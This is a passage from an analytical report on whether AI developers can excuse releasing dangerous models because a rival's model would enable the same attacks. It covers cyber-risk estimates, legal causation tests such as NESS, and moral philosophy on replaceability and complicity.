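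The size of the increase is much less certain. For ransomware, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times as large. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed on probabilities but differed on quantities, such as the number of attackers. One human expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

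Because the method links risk to benchmark scores, a developer could enter its own score and a rival's, then subtract one risk estimate from the other. Some of the experts' errors would cancel out. Even if they overstated every risk tenfold, the more dangerous model would still have the higher estimate, although the difference would be ten times too large. But the experts considered only about five levels of difficulty per benchmark, so the estimated difference between two similar models would depend almost entirely on how the researchers filled in the values between levels.

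### How the baseline drives the estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimate in dollars the harm from a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each type, they multiply the number of extra attacks that AI makes possible by the chance of success and the damage per success. If anyone could use the model through a public API, the total would be $67.9 billion a year.

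That figure assumes that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year. The source estimate has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so they repeat the calculation at both ends. The table shows the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Form of release | Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
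| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| API for approved users | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Every figure grows tenfold from left to right because the method treats the extra attacks as a fraction of the attacks that would happen anyway. Uncertainty about a world without AI therefore carries over directly to the estimate of what AI adds. Anterola and colleagues emphasize the comparison with $1 billion a year, a reference point from California's SB 53. The figures for public release exceed it in every column, while those for release to approved users stay below it.

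All four rows still compare the model with having no AI. Anterola and colleagues also give totals for weaker models on a public API, which allow other comparisons. A model at the level of GPT-5.5 would add about $55.9 billion, so going from there to Mythos Preview's level adds only $12 billion. For a model that never completes The Last Ones, their measure of hacking skill, the total is $49.9 billion, and going to Mythos Preview's level adds $18 billion. If attackers already have either of these weaker models, the amount added is more than 70% below the original $67.9 billion.

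The effect is larger for open weights, which Anterola and colleagues assume do twice as much harm as a public API. The next table applies their central figures to a developer that publishes the weights of a model at the level of Mythos Preview, assuming attackers would otherwise use the best available alternative.

| What attackers already have | Harm from it, per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
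| No AI | $0 | $135.8 billion |
| GPT-5.5's level through a public API | $55.9 billion | $79.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5's level with open weights | $111.8 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Mythos Preview's level with open weights | $135.8 billion | $0 |

The added harm varies more than fivefold even without the last row. It ranges from $4.8 billion to $271.6 billion if we also allow for uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime.

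The small differences between models are also the least reliable part of the estimate, because they can depend on a few test runs. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ here only in how often they completed the simulated attack. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten. Using that figure reduces its advantage over GPT-5.5 from $12 billion to $3 billion, but reduces its total compared with no AI only from $67.9 billion to $58.9 billion.

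Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are weak and that most are their own assumptions. They leave out AI's help to defenders. If AI defences cancelled half of the added harm from the most common crimes, the $67.9 billion total would fall to about $43 billion. They also count only extra attacks, leaving out any improvement in existing criminals' success rates. Including that improvement would raise the total, possibly by more than defences would lower it. If AI raised those success rates to the levels assumed for the extra attacks in the six less sophisticated types of crime, the same inputs would add another $96.5 billion.

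They do not attempt a figure for biology. The yearly number of successful, sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, and there is no record of how often each stage of an attack succeeds. Experts can still offer estimates, but nobody can check those estimates against real events and correct them.

### What a developer can learn about a rival's model

A developer can fine-tune an open-weight rival, test it alongside its own model and use it as the control in a trial. It can usually test a closed rival only through that company's service, where filters may block the test questions. Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero on one of their tests of models working alone. That scoring is reasonable for estimating what an ordinary user gets today, but it understates what a closed model could do if its developer loosened the filters or somebody stole the weights.

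Companies normally want their own model to look better than the competition, but a developer that relies on the no-difference defence benefits if the rival model looks at least as dangerous. It therefore has a reason to work harder at drawing out the rival model's abilities than its own model's. An outside tester that spends the same effort on both, as UK AISI and CAISI could do, would give a more trustworthy comparison.

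None of these methods measures how many attackers would switch to the rival. The trials assign a model to each participant, and the tests and risk models leave out the choice of tool. Researchers could study switching by telling a control group that the new model is unavailable and recording what they use instead. This would be only a rough guide, because volunteers might search more or less hard for a substitute than criminals would. For hacking, incident reports could provide better evidence if investigators recorded which model each attacker had used and what the attacker had tried before it.

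## Causes that were not necessary: overdetermination and the NESS test

Researchers can use trials and risk models to forecast how many attacks a release will add, but a victim wants to know whether the release caused one particular attack. Even if an incident report identifies the model the attacker used, the developer can reply that the attacker would otherwise have used another. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how we define a cause.

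### Two fires and one house

Courts normally use the but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *Doull vs. Foster* (Kafker, 2021), an opinion for the highest court of Massachusetts, describes a case that suits the test well. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died of a disease that such clots can cause. An expert for the defence testified that the disease was already well established and that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had been negligent but had not caused the death.

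The but-for test breaks down when two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so under that test neither was a cause, and each person who lit one can argue that the other fire would have burned the house anyway. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, gives the similar example of two hunters who shoot a hill-walker at the same moment.

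Such a harm is overdetermined, which means more than one set of conditions was sufficient to produce it, so no single act was necessary. The merged fires are duplicate causes because both were at work when the house burned. In pre-emption, one sufficient cause produces the harm before another can take effect. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, discuss a person who swallows poison and then dies of a gunshot wound before the poison works. The but-for test fails here too, since the victim would have died without the shot. But most people would say the shot, not the poison, killed the victim. A good test should therefore count both fires as causes, and the shot but not the poison.

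Lawyers have tried to save the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. They argue that without the shot, the victim would not have died at that minute or lost so much blood. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that whoever picks the details has already decided what the causes are. If the description of a death includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for that death. An attack with model A would always differ in some detail from the attack that model B would have produced, so A's release would always pass the but-for test, as would the release of the text editor in which the attacker kept notes.

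Another repair treats the competing causes as a group, since the house would have survived if neither fire had occurred. But the group "fire A, fire B and a candle in the next town" is just as necessary, even though the candle played no part in burning the house down. The group of shot and poison is also necessary, so this repair does not distinguish the shot from the poison. For the two labs whose releases together add 9 percentage points of risk, the group calculation shows that the pair of releases matters, but not which model an attacker used.

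### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The act need not have been necessary for the harm itself.

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea in a 1959 book on causation in the law. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, stated it more formally, using the example of a house fire started by a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was a necessary part of one combination of conditions that was sufficient, and other combinations could also have started a fire. Mackie called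 this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

Mackie thought our ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer when lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the same straw. His account of what causes a single event required that no other sufficient combination of conditions be present. Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) allowed for several sufficient combinations at once, which makes the NESS test useful for overdetermined harms.

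Let *X* be the act and *Y* the harm. *X* is a cause of *Y* if there is a set of conditions *N* such that:

1. every condition in *N*, including *X*, actually held;
2. *N* is sufficient for *Y*;
3. *N* without *X* is not sufficient for *Y*.

The but-for test in effect fixes *N* as everything that actually happened. The NESS test lets us leave some of it out.

Let *N* contain fire A, a house in its path, enough fuel on the way, oxygen, the right wind and no fire brigade. *N* does not include fire B. These conditions are sufficient to burn the house, but they would not be without fire A, so fire A is a cause. Swapping the fires shows that fire B is also a cause.

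For the shot, *N* contains the bullet hitting the heart, the victim being alive at the time and the lack of a surgeon nearby. Without the bullet, the other conditions would not have killed the victim. A complete set for the poison would have to include the victim being alive when the poison took effect. That condition never held, so no complete set contains the poison, and the poison is not a cause.

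Suppose three people each put a dose of poison in a cup, and any two doses are enough to kill. No dose was necessary, because the other two would have killed the drinker. No dose was sufficient alone either, so expanding the but-for test to include acts sufficient by themselves would still not count any of them as a cause. But doses 1 and 2 together make a sufficient set, and dose 1 is a necessary element of it. Each dose belongs to such a pair, so each is a cause under the NESS test.

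Williams and colleagues' five asbestos mines have the same structure. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause the disease, so there are ten sufficient pairs, and each mine belongs to four. All five companies are therefore causes, although at least four would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. This assumes that the exposures acted together. If the disease had already begun after the second mine, the other three came too late, like the poison, and only the first two companies are causes. When nobody can find out which exposures caused the disease, courts need further rules, such as those for dividing damages among suppliers.

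### Three attacks on a hospital

The earlier example of an attack on a hospital's computers has three versions, all involving equally capable open-weight models from labs A and B.

In one version, the attacker uses model A and never touches B. The NESS test applies to each link in the causal chain. A's release and the attacker's decision to download the model were together sufficient for the attacker to have it. The attacker having and running the model, together with the hospital's unrepaired software, was sufficient for the shutdown. The first set would not be sufficient without the release, nor the second without the model. A's release is therefore a cause, even though the hospital would have lost its computers if lab A had released nothing. B's release is not a cause, because a matching chain would have to include the attacker running B, which never happened.

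Mackie considers a crime with the same structure. Smith and Jones commit it, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others. He concludes that their actions caused the crime, and that this agrees with what people would ordinarily say.

In another version, the attacker runs both models at once, and each produces a program that locks all the hospital's records at the same moment. As in the case of the two fires, both releases are causes. But if A's program locks the records at 2:00 and B's arrives at 2:05, when there is nothing left to lock, A's program has pre-empted B's. Whether B's release caused the harm could therefore depend on a five-minute difference in timing.

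In the last version, model A finds a flaw and model B turns it into a working attack, and neither could have done the other's part. Each release was necessary, so both tests count each one as a cause. If a third model could have found the flaw instead, A's release would not have been necessary, but it would still be a cause under the NESS test.

| What the attacker did | Would the harm have happened without A's release? | Is A's release a cause? | Is B's? |
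|---|---|---|---|
| Used A while B was available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used both, each sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used both, neither sufficient alone | No | Yes | Yes |

A release can therefore have no marginal risk and still cause harm. Suppose 100 attackers use model A and five succeed, but they would have done equally well with B. A's release has added no successful attacks, but it is a cause of all five. In the earlier example of partial substitutes, attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and the release adds 1.3 successes, but it is again a cause of five. A developer who reports 1.3 is measuring how many successful attacks the release added, while a lawyer who counts five clients is including every attack the release was a cause of.

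The count of five cannot replace marginal risk in deciding whether to allow a release. If every attacker would switch to an equally good model, withholding A would protect none of the five victims. Adding the counts across developers can also overstate the number of attacks. When the attacker runs both models and each is sufficient, the single attack on the hospital is counted once for each lab.

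### What "sufficient" has to mean

Fumerton and Kress argue that the NESS test works only if we already understand causation. If "sufficient" means that the conditions and the laws of nature together guarantee the result, then the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are sufficient for the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause that height.

Fumerton and Kress make the same point with a ship whose way to port was blocked by a collapsed bridge. A second bridge further up the river had also collapsed. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause of the delay, because the ship never got that far. They reply that it was still part of a set of conditions sufficient for the delay: the second bridge was down, the ship was below it, and there was no other route. On this reading, B's release is also a cause of an attack in which nobody used B, because a downloadable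 model, a determined attacker and a vulnerable hospital guarantee that the attack will happen somehow.

Wright answers that the set must be *causally* sufficient. In his usage, a causal law links a set of conditions to an immediate result, contains no superfluous conditions, and runs only from the conditions to the result. A set is causally sufficient if it includes all the conditions of such a law and they all actually held. For example, the law by which a fallen bridge stops a ship requires a ship at the bridge, and the law by which poison kills requires a victim who is still alive when the poison takes effect.

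This gives the right verdicts but is open to a charge of circularity. Fumerton and Kress say that a test resting on causal laws is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". Wright does not fully escape the charge. In a passage that Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Wright explains the direction of a causal law by saying that the conditions cause the result and not the reverse, which uses the word he set out to define.

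The circularity matters more for a philosopher than for a court. A judge in the hospital case can take it for granted that malicious programs lock files, and needs evidence about whose model wrote this one. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that the test may still be valuable for picking out the factual part of a causal judgment. The circularity is also no reason to return to the but-for test, which Wright and Puppe point out relies on causal laws too, since nobody can say what would have happened without an act unless they use such laws.

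Another objection concerns chance. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element decays, which might take thousands of years but happens after five minutes. Nothing in place beforehand guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb was apparently not part of a sufficient set. The but-for test correctly counts planting it as a cause. But both tests fail if another neighbour's ordinary bomb would have destroyed the house ten minutes later.

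Attacks with AI also depend on luck, since a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. The NESS test can account for this if the sufficient set includes the lucky event. The bomb and the decay were together sufficient for the explosion, and without the bomb the decay would have been harmless. In the same way, the release can be a cause of an attack that had only a 5% chance of success beforehand, if the set includes the answer the model actually gave.

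### Telling pre-emption from duplication

The NESS test has different results for duplicate and pre-empted causes, so anyone applying it must be able to tell them apart. Mackie discusses a patient whose condition at 4:00 guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00. An unrelated heart attack strikes at 4:50, and the patient dies at 5:00. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it pre-empted the stroke as a cause of death. If the stroke happened anyway, the death had two causes. The time of death is the same in both cases, so they can only be distinguished by examining what happened inside the body.

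Wright and Puppe report that the legal scholar Friedrich Toepel suggested that a close enough look at any apparent duplicate causes might show that one acted slightly earlier. They answer that fires or poisons that mix before reaching the victim reinforce each other no matter how closely anyone looks. They seem right about fires. But computers record events to a fraction of a second, so two programs that attack separately will seldom be recorded as acting at the same moment.

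*Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) calls overdetermined cases with several omissions the most difficult conceptually. Suppose a developer's monitoring detects an attack on a hospital and the developer sends no warning, but the hospital has nobody to read one. Either failure was enough to let the attack continue. One could call the two failures duplicate causes, or say that the developer's failure pre-empted the hospital's, because there was never a warning to read.

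### A version with equations

Formal work on causation makes some of these choices explicit. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers describes the NESS idea as a widely shared intuition, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl used as a starting point when defending his own definition of causation. Pearl represents a situation as a set of equations, each giving one event in terms of the events that directly produce it. Beckers treats these equations as Wright's causal laws.

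The attack in which the attacker prefers A but would fall back on B needs three equations:

- *UsesA* = *A*
- *UsesB* = *B* and not *UsesA*
- *Harm* = *UsesA* or *UsesB*

*A* is true if lab A releases its model, and *B* is true if lab B does. In Beckers's version of the NESS test, one event directly causes a second if it belongs to a set of actual values that is enough, under the second event's equation, to determine that event's value, and the rest of the set is not enough. An event causes the harm if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the harm. If both labs release, *A* makes *UsesA* true, which makes *Harm* true. *UsesB* is false, so no chain leads from *B* to the harm. As before, A's release is a cause and B's is not.

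Under these equations, if lab A withholds its model, the plain NESS test also counts that decision as a cause of the attack with B. The attacker does not use A's model, therefore uses B, and therefore does harm, and each step is a direct cause of the next. Beckers finds the same flaw in a standard example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, the test would count her not throwing as a cause of the bottle breaking, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

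The remedy combines NESS with a comparison to what would otherwise have happened. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the opposite choice would not also have been a NESS cause of the harm. This clears lab A of blame for withholding, but unfortunately it also means that A's release is not a cause, because withholding would have led to the same harm through B. The definition is close to the no-difference defence, and Beckers gives it up because of a similar case. A trainee assassin shoots a victim whom the supervisor would have shot if the trainee had lost his nerve. The trainee's shot obviously caused the death, but the earlier definition implies that it did not.

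Under Beckers's newer definition, the counterfactual NESS test, a cause must make a difference to how the harm comes about, but not necessarily to whether it does. A choice is a cause if it led to the harm along some path and the opposite choice would not have led there along the same path or part of it. Releasing A led to the harm through the use of A. Withholding A would have led there along a different path, through the use of B, so the release is a cause. If A is withheld instead, the path to the harm runs through the attacker's not using A and then using B. A release would have led to the harm along the first part of that path, the variable *UsesA*, so withholding is not a cause.

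The result still depends on the choice of equations. If an analyst replaces the first two with a single one, "a capable model is available = *A* or *B*", and makes the attack depend on that, B's release becomes a duplicate cause of an attack in which nobody used B. The original equations fit better if the attacker downloaded A and ran it, but the shorter version has some merit if the attacker only began planning because several suitable models were available. Choosing between them requires evidence about the attacker, which the formal definition cannot provide.

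### What courts do

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts may choose to adopt, makes the but-for test the general rule in § 26. Section 27 adds an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. A comment explains that a defendant should not escape liability "merely because of the fortuity of another sufficient cause".

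That wording covers the two fires but not the three doses, because one dose alone would have done nothing. Wright and Puppe criticise § 27 for similar reasons, and note that its official comments set out the better NESS approach. The comments therefore cover the asbestos mines, but the rule itself does not.

Massachusetts adopted the exception in *Doull v. Foster*. The patient's family had argued that the jury should have been asked whether the nurse's negligence was a "substantial contributing factor", a test courts had often used when a harm had several possible causes. The court rejected this argument. It reasoned that a harm can have many but-for causes, so the presence of several possible causes is no reason to abandon the but-for test. It also reasoned that the word "substantial" could lead juries to skip the question of causation or mix it with policy. The court kept the but-for test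 for most cases and dropped the substantial factor test even for multiple sufficient causes. It left the substantial factor test in place for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances, which were not at issue in *Doull*.

In the rare case of multiple sufficient causes, Massachusetts judges now give the jury the example of two campers whose careless campfires merge. Legal Newsline's *Plaintiffs lawyers take on causation too confusing, Massachusetts Supreme Court rules* quotes Kafker as saying that the jury need not make a but-for finding in such a case. The state's model instructions in *Premises Liability* (2024) include a supplement for multiple sufficient causes that are simultaneous.

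That last condition might be a problem for the hospital's lawyers. If the attacker used A while B sat unused on a website, the two models were not operating at the same time, so the supplement does not apply. The ordinary instruction in *Doull* was that "if the harm would have happened anyway, that Defendant is not liable", and lab A could quote it to the jury. Lab A would probably not win on that alone. By the same reasoning, the person who shot the poisoned victim would not have caused the death, and Wright and Puppe say that courts reject this result in cases of pre-emption as well as duplication. Many courts treat an act as a cause if it was either necessary or independently sufficient, which would include the release of A.

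Some courts are stricter. Wright and Puppe fault the US Supreme Court for insisting on the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), which concerned a heroin dealer whose customer died after taking several drugs. In *Paroline v. United States*, decided the same year, the court treated each person who possessed images of a child's abuse as a cause of her distress at their wide circulation, although no single person's possession was necessary for that distress. A developer would rather argue from *Burrage* than from *Paroline*, which is more useful to a victim.

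Few judges apply the NESS test by name. West found no American court expressly using it, and said British courts instead make separate exceptions to the but-for test. In one Scottish case, a worker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer responsible because the dust from that source had made a "material contribution" to the disease, a phrase West considers too vague to guide anyone. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports growing acceptance of NESS among courts that know about it. Wright invented the test's modern form, so he may overstate its acceptance. Kafker calls overdetermined harms "exceedingly rare", whereas Wright and Puppe say they are not rare. With several capable models free to download, attacks that would have happened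 anyway could become fairly common.

### From cause to liability

The NESS test counts an enormous number of things as causes. Fumerton and Kress describe two trains that collide because a switchman failed to pull a switch. The collision also required that Bill Gates was not standing beside the switchman to remind him, so Gates's absence passes the test too. In the hospital attack, the attacker's electricity supplier and the maker of the attacker's computer also pass. None of them is liable, because legal liability requires more than causation.

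A victim who sues for negligence must also show that the defendant breached a duty to take reasonable care. The nurse in *Doull* breached her duty without causing the death. A developer, by contrast, could cause an attack through a release that was reasonable when it was made. The substitutes available at the time might still count in the developer's favour, as part of the evidence about whether it took reasonable care.

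The harm must also be closely enough connected to the breach. Kafker describes this as asking whether the harm was within the foreseeable risk that made the conduct negligent. A judge or jury can excuse a trivial contribution at this stage, which might include a model only correcting the spelling in a ransom note. The bigger difficulty for a victim is that a criminal acted between the release and the harm. According to Wright and Puppe, an intervening cause can relieve the defendant of liability if the harm happened only because of it and it was highly unexpected. A developer would struggle to call an attack highly unexpected if it had simulated that attack in its own tests before release. Williams and colleagues make a related point about a company that adds safeguards against a risk and later weakens them because a competitor has weakened its own. The company can hardly argue that the risk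 was unforeseeable, because it has already acknowledged it.

The no-difference defence has a place at this stage, separate from causation. Wright and Puppe call it the "no worse off" limitation. A defendant who caused a harm may escape responsibility if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway through some other condition for which nobody is legally responsible. For example, the limitation might protect a person who carelessly burns down a house just before a natural wildfire reaches it. Lab A would find it much harder to use, because it would have to show that the attacker would almost certainly have switched to B and succeeded. That alternative is also another crime, committed with a model whose release may also have been negligent. If both labs were careless, neither could escape responsibility by pointing to the other's carelessness.

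## Whether it can be wrong to do what someone else would do anyway

A court may refuse to excuse a developer whose model caused a harm that would have happened anyway, but the developer could still have done nothing morally wrong. The fourth premise of the no-difference defence is that an act needs no restriction and deserves no blame if it leaves the outcome the same. Philosophers have argued about this premise since at least the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons, torture and groceries.

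### Glover's weapons scientist

A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that his country should not be doing this research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, thought this argument was very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. If the weapons will be just as deadly whoever develops them, by refusing he would lose a salary without protecting anyone.

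Glover also saw that the argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody will always agree to do it. Few people take the argument seriously in those cases, but disliking a conclusion does not show where the reasoning goes wrong. According to Pomona College's course summary *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. He limits the argument mostly by giving reasons to think such acts are rarer than they look.

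One mistake is to treat a small difference as no difference. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. A week later they come back with moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone. Glover's "principle of divisibility" holds that if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it, so each bandit is still responsible for the loss of a whole lunch.

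This is a good reply to a developer who says that adding 0.1 percentage points to a yearly risk is too little to matter, but not to one whose release adds no risk. Glover illustrates the difference with an electric heater and a vote. Leaving the heater on during a power shortage might prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, but an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. Releasing a model when a perfect substitute is available is like casting the extra vote.

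Glover does not think it helps to ask the scientist, as many people would, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a full description of the act includes what others would do. If every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise have taken it, the same weapons would get made. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to disastrous choices, such as one country disarming when its enemies will not.

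Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising reason to refuse the job. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not care to do. By refusing on principle, he might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job.

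A leading AI company's refusal to release a model would get attention, as Glover says a famous scientist's refusal would, so side effects give it a stronger reason not to release than they give a start-up. Some side effects also build on themselves, which Glover calls spirals. One of his examples is a currency that people sell because others are selling it. If each release of a dangerous model made the next seem more normal, a release could do harm even if attackers gained nothing from the model itself, though this harm would be hard to measure.

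Glover also says that if people generally believed that acts making no difference were acceptable, they would persuade themselves that all sorts of terrible acts made no difference. A developer judging its own release faces the same temptation. Someone could therefore accept the scientist's argument in theory and still not want companies to rely on it.

### Jobs that somebody else would take

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies similar reasoning to careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her work saves one extra life a week. An altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company likewise adds no carbon dioxide if the next applicant would have caused just as much. If she donates much of her salary, her donations help some people and her taking the job leaves nobody worse off. MacAskill argues that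 the people worst affected by climate change would want her to take the job if they knew all this.

Unlike carbon dioxide, which harms the same people whoever emits it, cyberattacks may harm different people depending on which model the attackers use. If attackers use model A instead of an equally good model B, they hit the same number of hospitals, but possibly different ones. Some of those hospitals would then have escaped if lab A had not released its model.

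MacAskill considers this problem using the example of a trader whose speculation hurts different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt. He thinks taking the job can still be the better choice if she does less harm than her replacement would, or if her donations do far more good than the harm she causes. By this standard, a developer whose release doesn't change the number of attacks would also need to show large benefits.

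He also limits the argument to which career is best for an altruist, not which careers are permissible. He does not defend "reprehensible" careers such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker, partly because a decent person could hardly do such work and partly because he sees strong moral reasons against it whatever the consequences. Because hit men are as replaceable as engineers, this means that even he makes exceptions to the fourth premise.

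The comparison with a single replacement may also be too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that replacements form a chain. The person who would have taken your job takes another one instead, displacing somebody else, and so on. Similarly, a rival AI lab that loses customers to a new model might cut its prices or publish its own weights, and a forecast that stops at the first step would miss these reactions.

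### George, Jim and whose act it is

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply in 1973. In his example, George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory. If he refuses, someone much keener will take it and produce more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because he is deeply opposed to such weapons and the job would make him act against his own commitments. Williams also objected more broadly that utilitarians hold us as responsible for what we fail to stop others doing as for what we do ourselves.

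Williams did not think this settled every case. In another of his examples, Jim can shoot one prisoner, who will die anyway, and so save 19 others. As MacAskill points out, Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy.

Integrity is an awkward basis for judging AI developers. It gives a company founded to make AI safe a strong reason not to release a dangerous model, but gives no such reason to a company that never cared about safety. Regulators can hardly be stricter with the first company because it cares more. Integrity matters more for individual employees, who may have good reason to resign even if the company replaces them the next day.

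Who commits an act matters in other cases too. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, who said in 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, someone else would supply the arms. The essay compares this with a case in which three young men meet an old man, and one of them insists that they rob him and will not be talked out of it. If one of the others commits the robbery instead, he is plainly still to blame.

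That seems right, but it does not support the essay's claim that consequentialists must agree. They compare an act with its alternatives, and here the old man loses his money either way. A developer also differs from the robber in an important way. The robber intends the robbery, while the developer at most helps with a crime by selling or publishing something that another person uses to commit it.

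### Helping with a wrong one cannot prevent

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any of them affected how much of the city burned. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, however little difference they make. On this view, an airman cannot excuse himself by saying that the city would have burned without him. But a lab that publishes model weights does not intend to take part in an attack by a gang it has never heard of, so Kutz's principle would apply to few developers.

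In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong, even without sharing its purpose. How bad this is depends on how serious the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and whether the person shared the wrongdoer's aim. A developer rarely shares an attacker's aim, but it may know a good deal about the danger if its own tests showed that the model could carry out the attack. A substitute makes the developer's contribution less important, but the developer still helped any attacker who used the model.

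Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be justified. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers partly controlled, which helped the killers too. Some agencies left and others stayed, and one can defend either choice.

Victims gain nothing when a developer avoids complicity, which weakens complicity as a reply to the fourth premise. A hospital has no reason to prefer that its attacker used model B. Complicity therefore seems a weak reason to ban a release that changes nothing. It is a better reason to say that a developer whose model was used, unlike one whose model was not, owes something afterwards, such as help with the repairs.

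### What two killers do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tried to explain how an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because of its effects. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Parfit held that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off, so neither X nor Y harms the man. He thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He blamed the assumption that only the effects of each single act matter, and listed it among five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

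Parfit's remedy was to look at what a group of people do between them. The man would have lived if neither X nor Y had fired, so as a pair they harm him, and each acts wrongly by doing his part even though his own shot harms nobody.

Parfit also limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who did not help to kill the man, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

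In the two-lab case, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10% if either lab A or lab B releases its model and 1% if neither does. When both release, neither lab could have lowered the risk alone. The smallest group that could have is the two labs together, so on Parfit's principle each release may be wrong. A related principle of his also requires each member of the group to know the facts and expect enough of the others to act. A lab that uses the no-difference defence can hardly deny meeting this condition, because its defence is that it expects the other lab to release.

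Suppose instead that B publishes its weights first and A follows. Parfit describes a similar case, in which X gives a man a fatal poison. Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately, and does it because the man is about to die anyway. If X had not poisoned him, Y would not have killed him, so the smallest group is X alone. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly.

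Lab A's responsibility therefore depends on what it would have done if B had held back. If A would have held back too, B alone is responsible for the extra risk. If A would have released its model regardless and mentioned B's only afterwards, both labs belong to the group responsible. On this principle, a substitute excuses only a developer whose decision depended on it. Internal records could show this, for example by documenting that the developer had shelved its model until the rival's came out.

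The principle works less well with more suppliers. Parfit describes five people who stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners. Any four would be enough, so no single smallest group saves the miners. The five asbestos mines raise the same problem, since any four of the companies could have prevented the disease. Parfit admits that his definition needs a further claim for cases like this, and he relies on what each person knew or had reason to believe.

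### Neither could have done better alone

The main objection to Parfit's principle is that it gives lab A nothing useful to do. If B is going to release anyway, the risk is 10% whether or not A holds back. Under the principle, A and B acted wrongly together because a better outcome was possible, but A had no power to bring that outcome about.

Parfit (1988) came to agree, writing in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what we do together. He now held that the two killers together acted wrongly, but that neither did individually if we judge only by what actually happened. Blame depends instead on what each had reason to believe.

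- If the two shots were a coincidence, each man thought he was shortening the victim's life, so each is as guilty as a murderer.
- If the men had agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, and that was wrong.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot and they had no agreement, the consequences give neither a reason to hold back. Any blame depends on why they shot.

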